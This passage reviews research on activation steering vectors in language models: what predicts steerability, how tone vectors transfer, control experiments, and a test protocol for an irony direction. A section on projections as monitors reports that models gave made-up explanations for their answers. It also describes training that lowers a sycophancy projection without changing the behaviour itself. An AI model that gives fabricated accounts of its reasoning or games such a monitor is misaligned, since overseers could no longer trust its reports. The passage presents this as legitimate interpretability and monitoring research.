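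Tone directions extracted from different text formats have been tested less strictly. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracts vectors for humorous, impolite, sycophantic and evil personas from descriptions, stories and dialogues. It reports that such vectors are informative across a model's training checkpoints, but the analysis concentrates on cases where steering had a positive effect, so it doesn't report a failure rate.

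### Why disagreement between pairs matters

Braun looked for properties of the training activations that predict how well steering works. One is agreement between the pairs, which he measured as the average cosine similarity between each pair's activation difference and the mean difference. Datasets with more agreement had larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable questions, and both rank correlations were statistically significant.

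A small example shows why. Suppose that every difference has length 5, and that an input shows more of the trait to the extent that steering moves its activation along its own pair's difference:

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences that agree | (5, 0) | (5, 0) | (4, 3) | (4, −3) | (4.5, 0) |
| Movement after adding the mean | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.6 | |
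| Differences that disagree | (5, 0) | (3, 4) | (3, −4) | (−3, 4) | (2, 1) |
| Movement after adding the mean | 2 | 2 | 0.4 | −0.4 | |

Each activation would have to move by 5 to reach its positive partner. When the differences agree, adding their mean moves all four most of the way. When they disagree, two inputs move less than halfway, one hardly moves, and one is anti-steerable, meaning it moves away from its partner. Increasing the strength doesn't fix this. Doubling it changes the last row to 4, 4, 0.8 and −0.8, so the fourth input moves further in the wrong direction.

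Disagreement also shortens the mean, here from 4.5 to 2.2. In Braun's most steerable datasets, the individual differences were about twice as long as their mean, and in the least steerable ones they were more than four times as long. If all the differences in a dataset had the same length, these ratios would correspond to average cosine similarities with the mean of about 0.5 and less than 0.25. Even the best datasets therefore contain a lot of disagreement, although some of it probably comes from unrelated content that has little effect on the answer.

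The other predictor is how well the positive and negative activations separate along the mean difference. Braun measured it with the discriminability index

d′ = |m⁺ − m⁻| / √((s₊² + s₋²) / 2)

where m⁺ and m⁻ are the average projections of the two sides and s₊ and s₋ are their standard deviations. On his scale the averages are 1 and −1. If both standard deviations are 0.4, d′ is 5 and the two groups hardly overlap. If both are 1, d′ is 2 and, with bell-shaped distributions, about 16% of each group falls on the wrong side of the midpoint. Datasets with a higher d′ also had larger effects and fewer anti-steerable questions.

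A trained classifier could separate the two groups even in a dataset whose direction steered badly. The separation is weak evidence of a usable direction, because Braun measured it on the same activations he used to train the classifier.

### Which predictors hold up

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested four predictors on six newer models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, using 38 datasets that cover personas, truthfulness and safety. The first predictor, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the squared length of the mean difference divided by the total scatter of each side's activations around that side's average. It resembles Braun's d′, but includes scatter in every direction, not only along the vector. The second, agreement, is the same average cosine similarity that Braun used. The third, manifold capacity,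 is higher when a flat boundary can separate the two sides in fewer random dimensions. The fourth, intrinsic dimension, is an estimate of how many dimensions the pair differences occupy.

The table gives each predictor's correlation with steerability, first as the range over the six models, then for all the models together after Bhattarai and Alhanai removed average differences between datasets or between layers:

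| Predictor | Six models | Without dataset differences | Without layer differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

The signal-to-noise ratio and agreement survive best. Manifold capacity is a weaker predictor and harder to compute, and intrinsic dimension is of little use.

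Some of the correlation may come from the length of the mean difference. Steerability is the change in behaviour per multiple of the mean difference, so a longer mean difference tends to give higher steerability even if its direction is no better. Greater length also raises the signal-to-noise ratio. This objection applies less to Braun's result for anti-steerable questions, because lengthening a vector does not by itself reverse its effect on behaviour.

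Bhattarai and Alhanai also created artificial activations in which they knew the true direction of the feature. How closely the mean difference matched that direction correlated at 0.91 with the signal-to-noise ratio and at 0.90 with the agreement between the pairs' differences. How much the features overlapped made almost no difference to either correlation. However, the other features in this data were random noise, and a confound that occurs in every pair would also make the differences agree.

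Agreement among the differences between paired prompts is useful for comparing behaviours within one format, but much less useful for choosing a format. When Braun's prompts contained an instruction but no answer, a vector from only 10 pairs usually had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from all the pairs. Vectors from answer letters alone needed many more pairs to become that stable, yet the instruction vectors did not steer better. A likely reason is that every instruction pair contained the same two opposed instructions, so their differences would agree whether or not they captured the behaviour.

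*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes another predictor, a concept's highest linear accessibility at any layer. In five models, it had rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect. Steering in that paper meant raising the probability of one correct answer token, which is even less like changing tone than the multiple-choice tests are.

### From answer letters to ordinary questions

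A vector that works on new multiple-choice questions may fail when someone asks the same thing in conversation. Hao, Panda and colleagues tested this with Llama 3 8B and 70B in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025). They computed vectors from multiple-choice pairs for behaviours such as agreeableness, honesty and seeking power. On held-out questions from the same datasets, the vectors made the intended answers more likely at strengths up to about 2 in the 8B model and 6 in the 70B model.

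They then had another model write 540 questions that were more realistic, covering nine behaviours. Half offered a choice between two options in ordinary language, and half were open-ended, such as one about whether leaders should centralise decisions during a crisis. Llama 3 70B rated how much the steered answers showed the behaviour and how coherent they were. On average across the behaviours, the vectors had no clear effect on answers to either kind of question, with at most a slight trend in the intended direction between strengths −2 and 2.

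Transfer the other way, from instructions to multiple-choice questions, also failed in the smaller model. Hao and colleagues built vectors from single pairs of instructions, for example one about maximising control over decisions and one about deferring authority to humans. The 70B model did respond to these vectors in the intended direction.

These results are more negative than those of Tan and colleagues, who changed the instruction but kept the questions and answer letters. Some multiple-choice vectors may still transfer, because an average over nine behaviours can hide one that works, and Hao and colleagues did not check the judge's ratings against people's. Panickssery and colleagues had earlier found modest effects on free answers, including for sycophancy. Still, a vector's success with answer letters is not enough reason to expect it to work in conversation.

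### Tone in summaries and emails

Vectors for tone are more likely to work in other contexts, since researchers can extract them from ordinary text. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) built vectors from 100 pairs of texts that differ mainly in sentiment, toxicity, readability or topic, and used them to steer summaries of chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers in 13 models. The vectors for sentiment, readability and topic worked on all three kinds of document. In the smallest Llama model, the average sentiment of news summaries rose from −0.08 without steering to 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2. An instruction to be optimistic raised it to 0.27. In larger models, instructions and steering were about equally effective.

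The sentiment vector transferred from short example texts to a different task. But sentiment is an easier case than irony, which depends on how a remark fits its situation. Individual words carry much of a text's sentiment, and a summary gives the model many places to use positive ones.

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested a wider range of styles, with 36 traits that include sarcastic, formal, sharply critical and intensely emotional writing. They extracted the vectors from answers to short questions, such as what makes a good cup of coffee, written under instructions to show or avoid the trait. They chose the layer and strength for each trait using five similar questions. They used the vectors to steer 125 summaries and 100 emails by Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

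Even on the short questions, success varied greatly between traits. Formal tone, informal tone, rhetorical questions and bullet points were among the ten most effective traits in both models. Rhyme, screenplay format and the style of a tweet were among the ten least effective in both. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that traits work best when they affect the whole text and resemble styles that models often use. A constant vector added at every token is poorly suited to rhyme, which matters mainly at the ends of lines. Irony may have the same difficulty, since it often depends on one remark, though sarcasm is on neither list.

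Many traits became weaker in the new tasks, more often in summaries than in emails. Addressing the reader as "you" and organising the text under headings transferred poorly in both models, while the style of a tweet became much stronger in both. How well a vector works on short questions therefore doesn't reliably predict how well it works elsewhere, where it may do worse or better.

Part of the gap may come from the measurement, since one judge model scored the short answers from 0 to 100 and another scored the summaries and emails from −2 to 2. Subbiah and colleagues also did not compare each vector with one extracted from summaries or emails, which measuring relative steerability requires. Without that comparison, a weak result could mean that the vector transfers badly or that the task limits how strongly the style can be expressed.

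*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* compares pairs of vectors for traits including formality, politeness and sentiment, and reports that vectors with very different directions have similar effects across varied prompts. In Llama, two sentiment vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54, yet their outputs differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. But two vectors would also give similar outputs if neither had much effect, so such a comparison must also include the unsteered output to show that a tone vector transfers.

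Researchers have tested irony and approval in different ways, so the evidence for each has different gaps. They have tested approval, in the sense of agreeing with a user, on multiple-choice questions under changed instructions. They have tested irony on new texts and in other languages, and one test on emails included sarcasm. The figures for anti-steerable inputs come from multiple-choice questions. A comparable figure for irony would require scoring many steered and unsteered continuations of each prompt, because the model's word choice varies between samples.

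### Strength and the quality of the text

When a vector has too little effect in a new context, increasing its strength helps only up to a point. In the summaries that Braun and colleagues steered, quality fell substantially at strengths above 2. At first, the summaries included made-up facts that suited the target, such as good news to go with a positive tone. At higher strengths, they repeated words associated with the vector. This is probably because the steered activations lie far from any that the later layers processed during training.

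Invented facts are easy to miss because a sentiment classifier may still give the summary a high score. They were more common with steering for sentiment than for readability, which can change without altering what the text reports. A vector for irony or approval could have a similar effect if the model invents a situation that deserves the remark. Scores for tone and coherence would not reveal this, so someone also has to compare the text with its source.

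There may be no useful range of strengths for toxicity. In Llama 8B, the summaries deteriorated at strengths above 1, but toxic language appeared only from about 2. Braun and colleagues attribute this to the model's safety training. Subbiah and colleagues found a similar limit for some harmless styles. They steered towards each trait as strongly as they could while keeping average coherence at 75 out of 100 or more, but several traits barely appeared. Both trait expression and coherence declined when they combined more vectors.

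Larger models generally tolerate more steering, but not by every measure. In the study by Hao and colleagues, Llama 3 70B lost coherence more slowly than the 8B model as steering strength increased, but steering did more harm to its score on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects. Building the vectors from more examples reduced the damage. At strength 2, vectors built from a single example lowered the 70B model's score by 60.0% and the 8B model's by 30.7%, while vectors built from 89 examples lowered the 70B model's score by 8.4% and raised the 8B model's by 3.7%.

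Hao and colleagues also report that steering at strength 1 was harmful, because it made the unsteered model's usual answers less likely on almost every topic. This measure is too strict for judging quality. A vector that makes a model ironic must make its usual sincere answers less likely, even if the ironic ones are just as well written.

Adding an instruction to a weak vector can strengthen the effect with less loss of quality than steering more strongly. In Gemma 12B, steering at strength 0.5 with a matching instruction changed the sentiment of summaries about as much as steering at strength 1.5 alone. The instruction itself had little effect on quality, so Braun and colleagues got their best balance between control and quality from the combination. The advantage shrank at higher strengths.

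## How to test whether a direction measures the trait

Whoever writes the prompt pairs also names the direction, and confounds in the pairs can make that name wrong. The name is therefore a hypothesis that takes several experiments to test.

### Four kinds of evidence

Zou and colleagues sort the possible experiments into four kinds:

| Evidence | What the researcher does | Positive result for irony | What it leaves open |
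|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Projects new texts onto the direction | Ironic texts score higher than sincere ones | A confound could produce the same scores |
| Manipulation | Adds or subtracts the vector | The model's remarks become more or less ironic | Other vectors might do the same, and the model may not use this one when nobody is steering |
| Termination | Removes the direction's component | A model told to be ironic no longer manages it | The removal may have damaged much more than irony |
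| Recovery | Removes the trait completely, then restores this component | The irony returns | Restoring a different component might also work |

Termination suppresses activity along the direction to test whether it is necessary for the trait, like a lesion study in neuroscience. Recovery removes that activity and then restores it, to test whether it is sufficient to bring the trait back. Zou and colleagues relied mainly on correlation and manipulation in their experiments.

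If a model stays ironic after a researcher removes the irony direction, the direction may still measure irony, because other directions may carry the same information. A recovery test restores the removed component to see whether the irony returns. If the researcher removed only that component, restoring it recreates the original activation, so the test can't fail. The researcher has to remove more, for example by replacing the ironic text's activation with that of its sincere counterpart, and then restore only the component along the irony direction.

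A concept-swapping experiment shows why it helps to separate these steps. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, used unfinished sentences that describe a concept without naming it. One describes a black hole and asks for the name of its boundary, so the answer is "event horizon". Each sentence has a partner that asks the same thing about a different concept. The researchers removed the first concept's component from the activations, added the partner's, or did both. The table shows how often each answer was among Llama-3.1-8B's ten most probable continuations:

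| Change to the activations | Original answer | Partner's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the original concept | 33.1% | 4.0% |
| Add the partner's concept | 38.7% | 39.6% |
| Do both | 17.2% | 45.5% |
| Add a random vector of matched size | 89.6% | 3.6% |

Removing a concept (termination) suppressed its answer without supplying a new one, so termination and manipulation gave different information. The researchers added random vectors but did not remove comparable ones, so general damage to the model may explain part of the fall to 33.1%.

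### Why good detectors can be poor steering vectors

In an earlier example, the mean difference was (3, 1), and the activations had a variance of 9 in the first number and 1 in the second. Linear discriminant analysis then gave the direction (1, 3). Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied the directions between these two extremes, using the formula

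w ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ (μ⁺ − μ⁻)

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a number that dilutes the effect of the scatter. With λ = 0 the formula gives the discriminant, and as λ grows it approaches the mean difference. For the example, assuming bell-shaped scatter, the results are:

| λ | Direction | AUROC | Share of a push that lies along the mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 3) | 0.84 | 60% |
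| 5, the average variance | (9, 7) | 0.81 | 94% |
| Very large | (3, 1) | 0.78 | 100% |

If a steering vector changes the behaviour only through its component along the mean difference, the direction that best detects the trait is the worst of the three for steering. Sadeghi and Becker found that this assumption correctly predicted where steering would work best for truthfulness and sentiment in all three of their models.

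To compare vectors fairly, they matched them by side effect. On neutral sentences from Wikipedia, they measured how much steering changed the model's predictions:

K = average of Σ p₀ log(p₀ / p₁)

The sum runs over all possible next tokens, and p₀ and p₁ are a token's probabilities without and with steering. If there were only two tokens and steering moved their probabilities from 50% each to 40% and 60%, K would be about 0.02. Each vector was scaled to produce the same K, so none could outperform the others just by disturbing the model more.

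Detection was best when λ was close to the average variance, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering was strongest when λ was between 10 and 316 times the average variance, which gives a direction much closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, the best detector changed the model's answers only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did. For sentiment, the best detector steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two steered 27% to 56% better than the mean difference. That advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third when the researchers used matching texts for detection and steering.

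A mean difference with an AUROC of 0.60 can therefore still be a good steering vector. Conversely, a probe can detect a trait perfectly while the mean difference fails to steer the model as intended. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of Norlandia. From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated the two kinds of question perfectly, but adding the mean difference made the model refuse less often and invent more answers.

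A second vector separated the questions about equally well but had the opposite effect. Galeone and colleagues built it by subtracting the output weights for confident opening words such as "The" from those for cautious ones such as "Unfortunately". It cut the share of invented answers from about 70% to 40%. The two vectors were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.11. Many different directions can therefore detect the same thing. The mean difference seems to have captured how the questions were built more than what makes the model refuse. A vector could likewise detect ironic remarks perfectly without making the model's own remarks ironic.

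*What Can We Actually Steer?* reports that the distance between the positive and negative activations explained only 0.2% of the variation in steering success. Galeone and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between detecting and steering directions did not predict whether a behaviour could be steered either.

### Random, shuffled and wrong-trait vectors

A change in the output after steering is evidence for a direction only if other vectors don't produce the same change. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compares mean-difference vectors with three kinds of control:

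- Random vectors of the same length test whether any equally large push would work.
- Vectors computed after shuffling the labels test whether the examples and the method produce an effect without the trait.
- Vectors with the same side effect on unrelated prompts test whether general disruption explains the result.

Across 109 combinations of settings, the real vectors had an average effect of 0.124 in the intended direction on held-out prompts, while all three controls stayed near zero. However, each comparison used only 20 control vectors, too few to judge individual settings precisely.

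Contrastive vectors also differ from random ones in how strongly the later layers respond to them. Researchers tested this in three models with mean differences for English and Mandarin, Python and Haskell, and male and female. They rotated an early activation towards each vector without changing its length, then measured how far the activation near the end of the model moved. For a stricter comparison, they took the random directions from differences between random web texts, which follow the activations' natural variation. Small rotations towards these random directions had little effect, and contrastive vectors produced a strong response at much smaller angles than the random directions did. These preliminary results suggest that the contrastive vectors correspond to something the model uses. They don't show that it is the intended trait, since a vector that captures hashtags rather than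 irony might pass the same test.

Random vectors alone are too easy a control. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) steers models towards particular tasks. In Llama, the intended vector had an effect of 0.824, while four comparison vectors of equal length had effects between −0.316 and 0.085. In Qwen, the intended vector scored 0.544, which was higher than a random vector (0.175) but lower than three other structured vectors (0.612 to 0.665).

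The same paper changes which labels stand for which answers while keeping the task the same. The unsteered models followed the new labels, but the steering effect did not reverse with them. An approval vector may only make "yes" more likely, so it needs a similar test in which "Should I keep it?" is changed to "Should I drop it?"

*Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) recommends using a vector for a directly competing trait, built in the same way, as the wrong-trait control. Like the vector being tested, this control includes the effects of being told to adopt a style or position, which a random vector lacks. In that paper, vectors for competing ethical frameworks did not show distinct effects.

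Suppose that vectors for irony and metaphor change the rates of both by these amounts, in percentage points:

| | Irony | Metaphor |
|---|---|---|
| Irony vector | +20 | +15 |
| Metaphor vector | +14 | +25 |

The irony vector looks strong on its own because it raises irony by 20 points, but the metaphor vector raises it by 14, so the advantage is only 6 points. A comparison like this reveals the kind of overlap that Liu and colleagues found between figures of speech, but it can also exaggerate the irony vector's effect. If the metaphor vector lowered irony by 10 points, the advantage would be 30, although the irony vector would still add only 20. The test therefore needs a random or neutral vector as well as the metaphor vector.

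We can also split the two vectors into a shared part, their average, and a distinguishing part, half their difference. If both vectors have length 1 and their cosine similarity is c, the average has length √((1 + c)/2) and half the difference has length √((1 − c)/2). With c = 0.8, these lengths are 0.95 and 0.32, so most of each vector is shared. Steering with the difference alone tests whether the distinguishing part is related to irony.

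### Which other behaviours change

Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, distinguish three kinds of specificity. General specificity means that steering preserves fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means that steering doesn't change closely related behaviours. Robust specificity means that steering still doesn't change those related behaviours when the prompts change.

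One study tested steering meant to stop models from refusing harmless requests. General abilities mostly survived, and so did the related behaviour the researchers wanted to preserve, as long as the test prompts resembled the training prompts. When conditions changed, that behaviour deteriorated in all four models, even when the researchers had included examples to protect it. An irony vector could similarly leave factual answers intact in casual conversation but damage them in news summaries, which testing in both settings would reveal.

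A specificity matrix shows how each vector affects each behaviour. Yap tested vectors for five agent traits and divided each vector's effect on its own trait by its largest effect on any other trait. None of the ratios exceeded 1. The persistence vector changed persistence by 0.52 standard deviations and autonomy by 1.29, a ratio of 0.4. Vennemeyer and colleagues reported ratios above 20 for some of their agreement and praise vectors, though the model's starting behaviour inflated some of these ratios.

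Two vectors can differ even when the ratio is low. With Yap's autonomy vector, 48% of the model's tool calls ran code and 44% searched the web, while with his tool-use vector, 88% searched the web. A matrix can miss such differences if its measures are too coarse, and it can't show side effects that nobody measured.

### Asking the model or counting words

Direct questions and instructions are cheaper than activations, so a direction is useful only if it adds something to them. The *AXBENCH* comparison by Wu and colleagues includes these alternatives as well as fine-tuning and sparse autoencoders:

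| Method | Detection, AUROC | Steering, 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both uses | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Asking or instructing the model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | |
| A sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoReFT, the best fine-tuning method | | 0.741 |

The mean difference ranked first of twelve methods for detection, though its lead over the linear probe and ReFT-r1 was not statistically significant. It ranked sixth of twelve for steering, behind prompting, three kinds of fine-tuning and ReFT-r1.

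Word counts scored almost as well as the mean difference, even though the test included texts that used a related word with a different meaning. Many of the concepts come from sparse autoencoder labels, which tend to describe particular words or topics. For such concepts, a high AUROC is weak evidence that a direction captures anything beyond vocabulary.

Irony allows a stricter test. A classifier that only adds up scores for individual words can't exceed an AUROC of 0.5 on the four balanced weather texts, so a higher AUROC must come from how the words combine.

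Comparing a direction with asking the model is fair only if the question is good, such as the request for truthfulness ratings in Zou and colleagues' TruthfulQA test. For steering, the instruction should ask for the behaviour the vector is meant to produce, and the judge should score both sets of answers without knowing which method produced them. *AXBENCH* covers only two Gemma 2 models from 2024, so its ranking of methods may not hold for newer models.

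### Projections as monitors

Researchers use projections onto a direction as a proxy for the trait, to monitor a model while it runs or during training. This works only if the projection still tracks the trait when the model's situation or weights change.

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied explanations in which Qwen3-8B gave made-up reasons for its answers. They projected the activations onto three roughly independent trait vectors, chosen from an initial nine: sycophantic, evil and dishonest. Sycophancy had the highest correlation with the activations, at up to 0.56, compared with 0.44 for evil and 0.41 for dishonesty.

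Dropping overlapping vectors avoids counting the same signal several times, but it doesn't remove the overlap from the vectors that remain. If a politeness vector had a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the sycophancy vector, purely polite activations would still score as sycophantic. The reported figures are also the highest among 50 questions, so they overstate the typical result. One might expect invented explanations to score highest for dishonesty. A better test would compare them with candid explanations of the same answers.

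A student project in 2026 tested whether a projection keeps tracking sycophancy during training. Before training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the student computed a sycophancy vector at layer 20. Adding this vector with a coefficient of 2 raised a judge model's sycophancy score from 4 to 90 out of 100, so the vector had passed a manipulation test.

The training used science questions in which the user states a wrong answer. One version of the model earned a reward only for correct answers. Another also lost reward when a judge model found that its reply deferred to the user. A third lost reward for a high projection as well. On 200 new questions, the changes from the original model were:

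| What the reward contained | Judge's score, 0 to 100 | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | −2.97 | −0.06 |
| Correctness and a penalty for deference, first run | −4.43 | +0.29 |
| Correctness and a penalty for deference, second run | −7.48 | +0.22 |
| Correctness and penalties for deference and projection | −1.69 | −2.76 |

When training penalised deferential text, the judge's score fell and the projection rose. The rise came from the new text, which the judge and the vector scored differently. When the original model processed the first run's replies, its projection rose by 0.32, almost the same as the trained model's rise of 0.29. The rise therefore does not mean that the model became more sycophantic internally while hiding it in the text.

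The vector and the judge may have measured different things. The vector came partly from instructions to flatter and reassure the user, while the judge's score was based on acceptance of the user's answer. A friendly correction could raise the projection and lower the judge's score, because praise and agreement can occur separately. The rises in the projection were also small, at about a tenth of its normal standard deviation, and the experiment covered one model, one trait and one type of task.

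When the projection was part of the training reward, it fell by more than a standard deviation, but the judge's score changed too little to distinguish from chance. About a quarter of the fall came from changes in how the model processed text, and the rest came from changes in the text itself. The projection term had a wider range than the judge's term, so lowering the projection could raise the reward more. A different balance between the two terms might have worked better. Still, a projection used in the training reward is no longer an independent measure of success.

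### Naming an activation without contrastive pairs

Any test of a vector on the same kind of data it was extracted from risks repeating a flaw in the contrastive pairs. Gong and colleagues' method, Concept Lens, gets its directions from the names of concepts instead of from contrastive pairs.

Concept Lens starts with a lens, a tool that converts an activation into a ranking of tokens. For a sentence about a black hole, "black" ranked eighth in one layer. Concept Lens gives the model such tokens, along with the original text, and has it complete the tokens into candidate phrases. It then puts each candidate into a fixed prompt that asks the model to keep the concept in mind and continues with a sentence about Paris. It subtracts the usual average from the activations at that sentence to get a vector for the candidate. Finally, it ranks all candidates and ordinary tokens by how well their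 vectors match the original activation.

Across five models and 2,400 sentences, the right concept ranked in the top ten for 36.6% of sentences with one lens and 54.5% with another, compared with 21.7% for an earlier method that used a fixed list of concepts. Most failures occurred because the right phrase was not among the candidates. When the researchers added it, it reached the top ten at least 80% of the time.

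In one example from Llama-3.1-8B, "humour or irony" ranked third when a phrase was sarcastic and 4,930th when the same phrase was sincere. This is only one example, but it suggests that the activation contains information about irony that the phrase alone does not determine.

One way to test a contrastive irony vector is to derive a second vector from the word "irony" by the same method and check whether the two rank new texts similarly. If they do, the first vector is less likely to be tracking a confound in the pairs, such as hashtags. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because the second vector may represent discussions of irony more than ironic remarks. The check is only partly independent, since both vectors come from the same model's activations.

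### A test protocol for an irony direction

The following protocol tests one irony direction in one model. Its sample sizes are reasonable starting points, not established standards.

The first step is to write 350 situations on varied subjects, such as weather, food, trains and exams, and turn each into four short texts, like the weather texts, with one for each combination of a good or bad event and a remark of praise or blame. The mean difference at the last token of the remark is computed from 200 situations. Another 50 are used to choose the layer, strength and cut-off, and the last 100 are used for testing. The passing scores should be fixed before anyone looks at the test results.

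The last 100 situations provide 200 ironic and 200 sincere texts. With that many independent texts, a useless direction would have an AUROC between about 0.44 and 0.56 in 19 of 20 cases. The reading tests are:

| Dataset | Control | Failing result |
|---|---|---|
| The 400 held-out texts | Chance, and a vector from shuffled labels | The AUROC is below 0.56, or no better than with shuffled labels |
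| The same texts, split into praise and blame | Each half against the other | Only ironic praise scores highly, so the vector depends on positive words |
| 100 white lies in the same situations | Ironic remarks with identical wording | White lies score as high, so the vector measures any clash between remark and situation |
| 100 sincere insults and 100 metaphors | Neutral remarks of similar length | They often exceed the cut-off, so the vector measures hostility or figurative language |
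| Texts with the suspected confounds reversed | The original AUROC | The AUROC falls below 0.5 |
| 500 ironic and 500 literal posts from one website, with labels from authors and from readers | Word counts, and asking the model | The projection does no better than the simpler methods |

To test a direction by steering, an experimenter can write 100 openings that give someone a reason to speak, such as "The train was two hours late. Anna turned to her friend and said:", and generate five continuations of each with the vector and five without. A judge model and at least two people then label the continuations without being told which ones were steered. The experimenter sets the strength of each comparison vector so that its side effect on neutral text matches that of the vector being tested.

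| Test | Control | Failing result |
|---|---|---|
| Add the irony vector | No steering | The irony rate does not rise, or rises on average but falls for many openings |
| Compare with arbitrary pushes | 20 vectors from differences between random texts | Any of them raises irony as much |
| Compare with related traits | Vectors for metaphor, hostility and negative sentiment | Any of them raises irony nearly as much |
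| Measure side effects | Rates of metaphor, hostility and factual errors, and average sentiment, without steering | One of them changes more than irony, in standard deviations |
| Repeat the side-effect test in emails and news summaries | The same measures in the original openings | Side effects appear only in the new texts |
| Tell the model to be ironic, then set the component to its sincere average | The same removal for the related vectors | Irony persists, or other styles suffer equally |
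| Give an ironic text its sincere twin's activation, then restore only the irony component | Restoring components along the related vectors | The model continues as if the remark were sincere, or a related vector works as well |
| Ask for irony in the prompt | The irony vector | The instruction works better with less loss of quality |

If the irony vector were just another random vector, it would beat all 20 others about one time in 21. The last row tests usefulness, since a vector can represent irony and still work less well than an instruction.

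The results determine what to call the vector. If it passes every reading test but fails the steering tests, "irony detector" is a fair name. If white lies score as high as ironic remarks, "clash between remark and situation" describes it better. Anyone who uses the vector as a monitor should repeat the reading tests after each round of training, with new texts that were not used to compute the reward.
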